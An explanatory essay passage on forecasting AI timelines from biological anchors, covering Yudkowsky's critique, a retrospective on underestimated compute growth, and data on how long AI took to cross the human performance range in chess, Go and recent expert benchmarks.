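Yudkowsky (2021) rejects the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue with invented versions of Moravec and of Cotra's foundation. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to help, and Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently. The compute needed for a given ability also falls as researchers learn more, and how fast it falls can't be worked out from biology. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the foundation's leaders, defends a more limited use in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He argues that such estimates can set limits on a forecast even if they can't give a date.

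According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that the median now looked about 20 years too late, and that the biology was not the main reason. Cotra had expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual gain was about 200%. A later version of her model expected effective compute, which combines hardware, spending and algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that compounds to a 140,000-fold increase instead of a 600-fold one. With the corrected figures, the later model gives a date of 2030.

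This supports part of Yudkowsky's case, because the forecast was wrong about the growth of knowledge, which he had said biology could not supply. But he had also expected researchers to switch to a completely different method, and as of early 2026 they hadn't. Effective compute had been a useful measure of progress throughout.

### Crossing the human range

If machines moved along evolution's path at a constant 13.5 million times its speed, they would pass from the weakest human chess player to the strongest almost at once. They would take about eight days if the difference between a beginner and a world champion had taken 300,000 years to evolve, which is as long as our species has existed.

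Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to passing the highest human rating. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, which estimate a player's strength from game results. A beginner is rated about 800, roughly the level of a program from 1957, though the sources for that early rating are weak. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, passing Garry Kasparov's record of 2851. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that it was the stronger player overall.

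Other games were slow too, according to AI Impacts (2020):

| Task | Range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| *StarCraft*, a strategy video game | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Naming objects in ImageNet photographs | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |

*The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) estimates that a chess program gains only 30 to 60 Elo points each time its computing power doubles. If computing power doubled every two years, the roughly 25 doublings over the 49 years would account for 750 to 1,500 of the roughly 2,050 points between a beginner and Kasparov. The rest must have come from better programs and specialized hardware. Grace warns that general AI might progress faster than game programs if more of its improvement came from better algorithms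 or more training data.

Since 2023 AI has crossed the human range much faster in many subjects. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, report that AI passed expert scores on well-defined tasks in science, mathematics, programming and medical diagnosis between 2023 and 2026. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) divides ability into four types and finds uneven progress across them. Models had passed every group of people on scientific knowledge and reasoning. As agents, they were only reaching the level of a skilled generalist in the summer of 2026. They had probably passed the average person but not experts on unfamiliar puzzles, and would overtake experts in 2027 or 2028 if the trend continued.

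Evolution's dates support the claim that people can build in decades some abilities that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, but they can't show which ability will come next or how long it will take. Anyone who had followed Moravec's ladder would have expected a robot that takes out the garbage long before a program that helps a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Claude did in November 2026.
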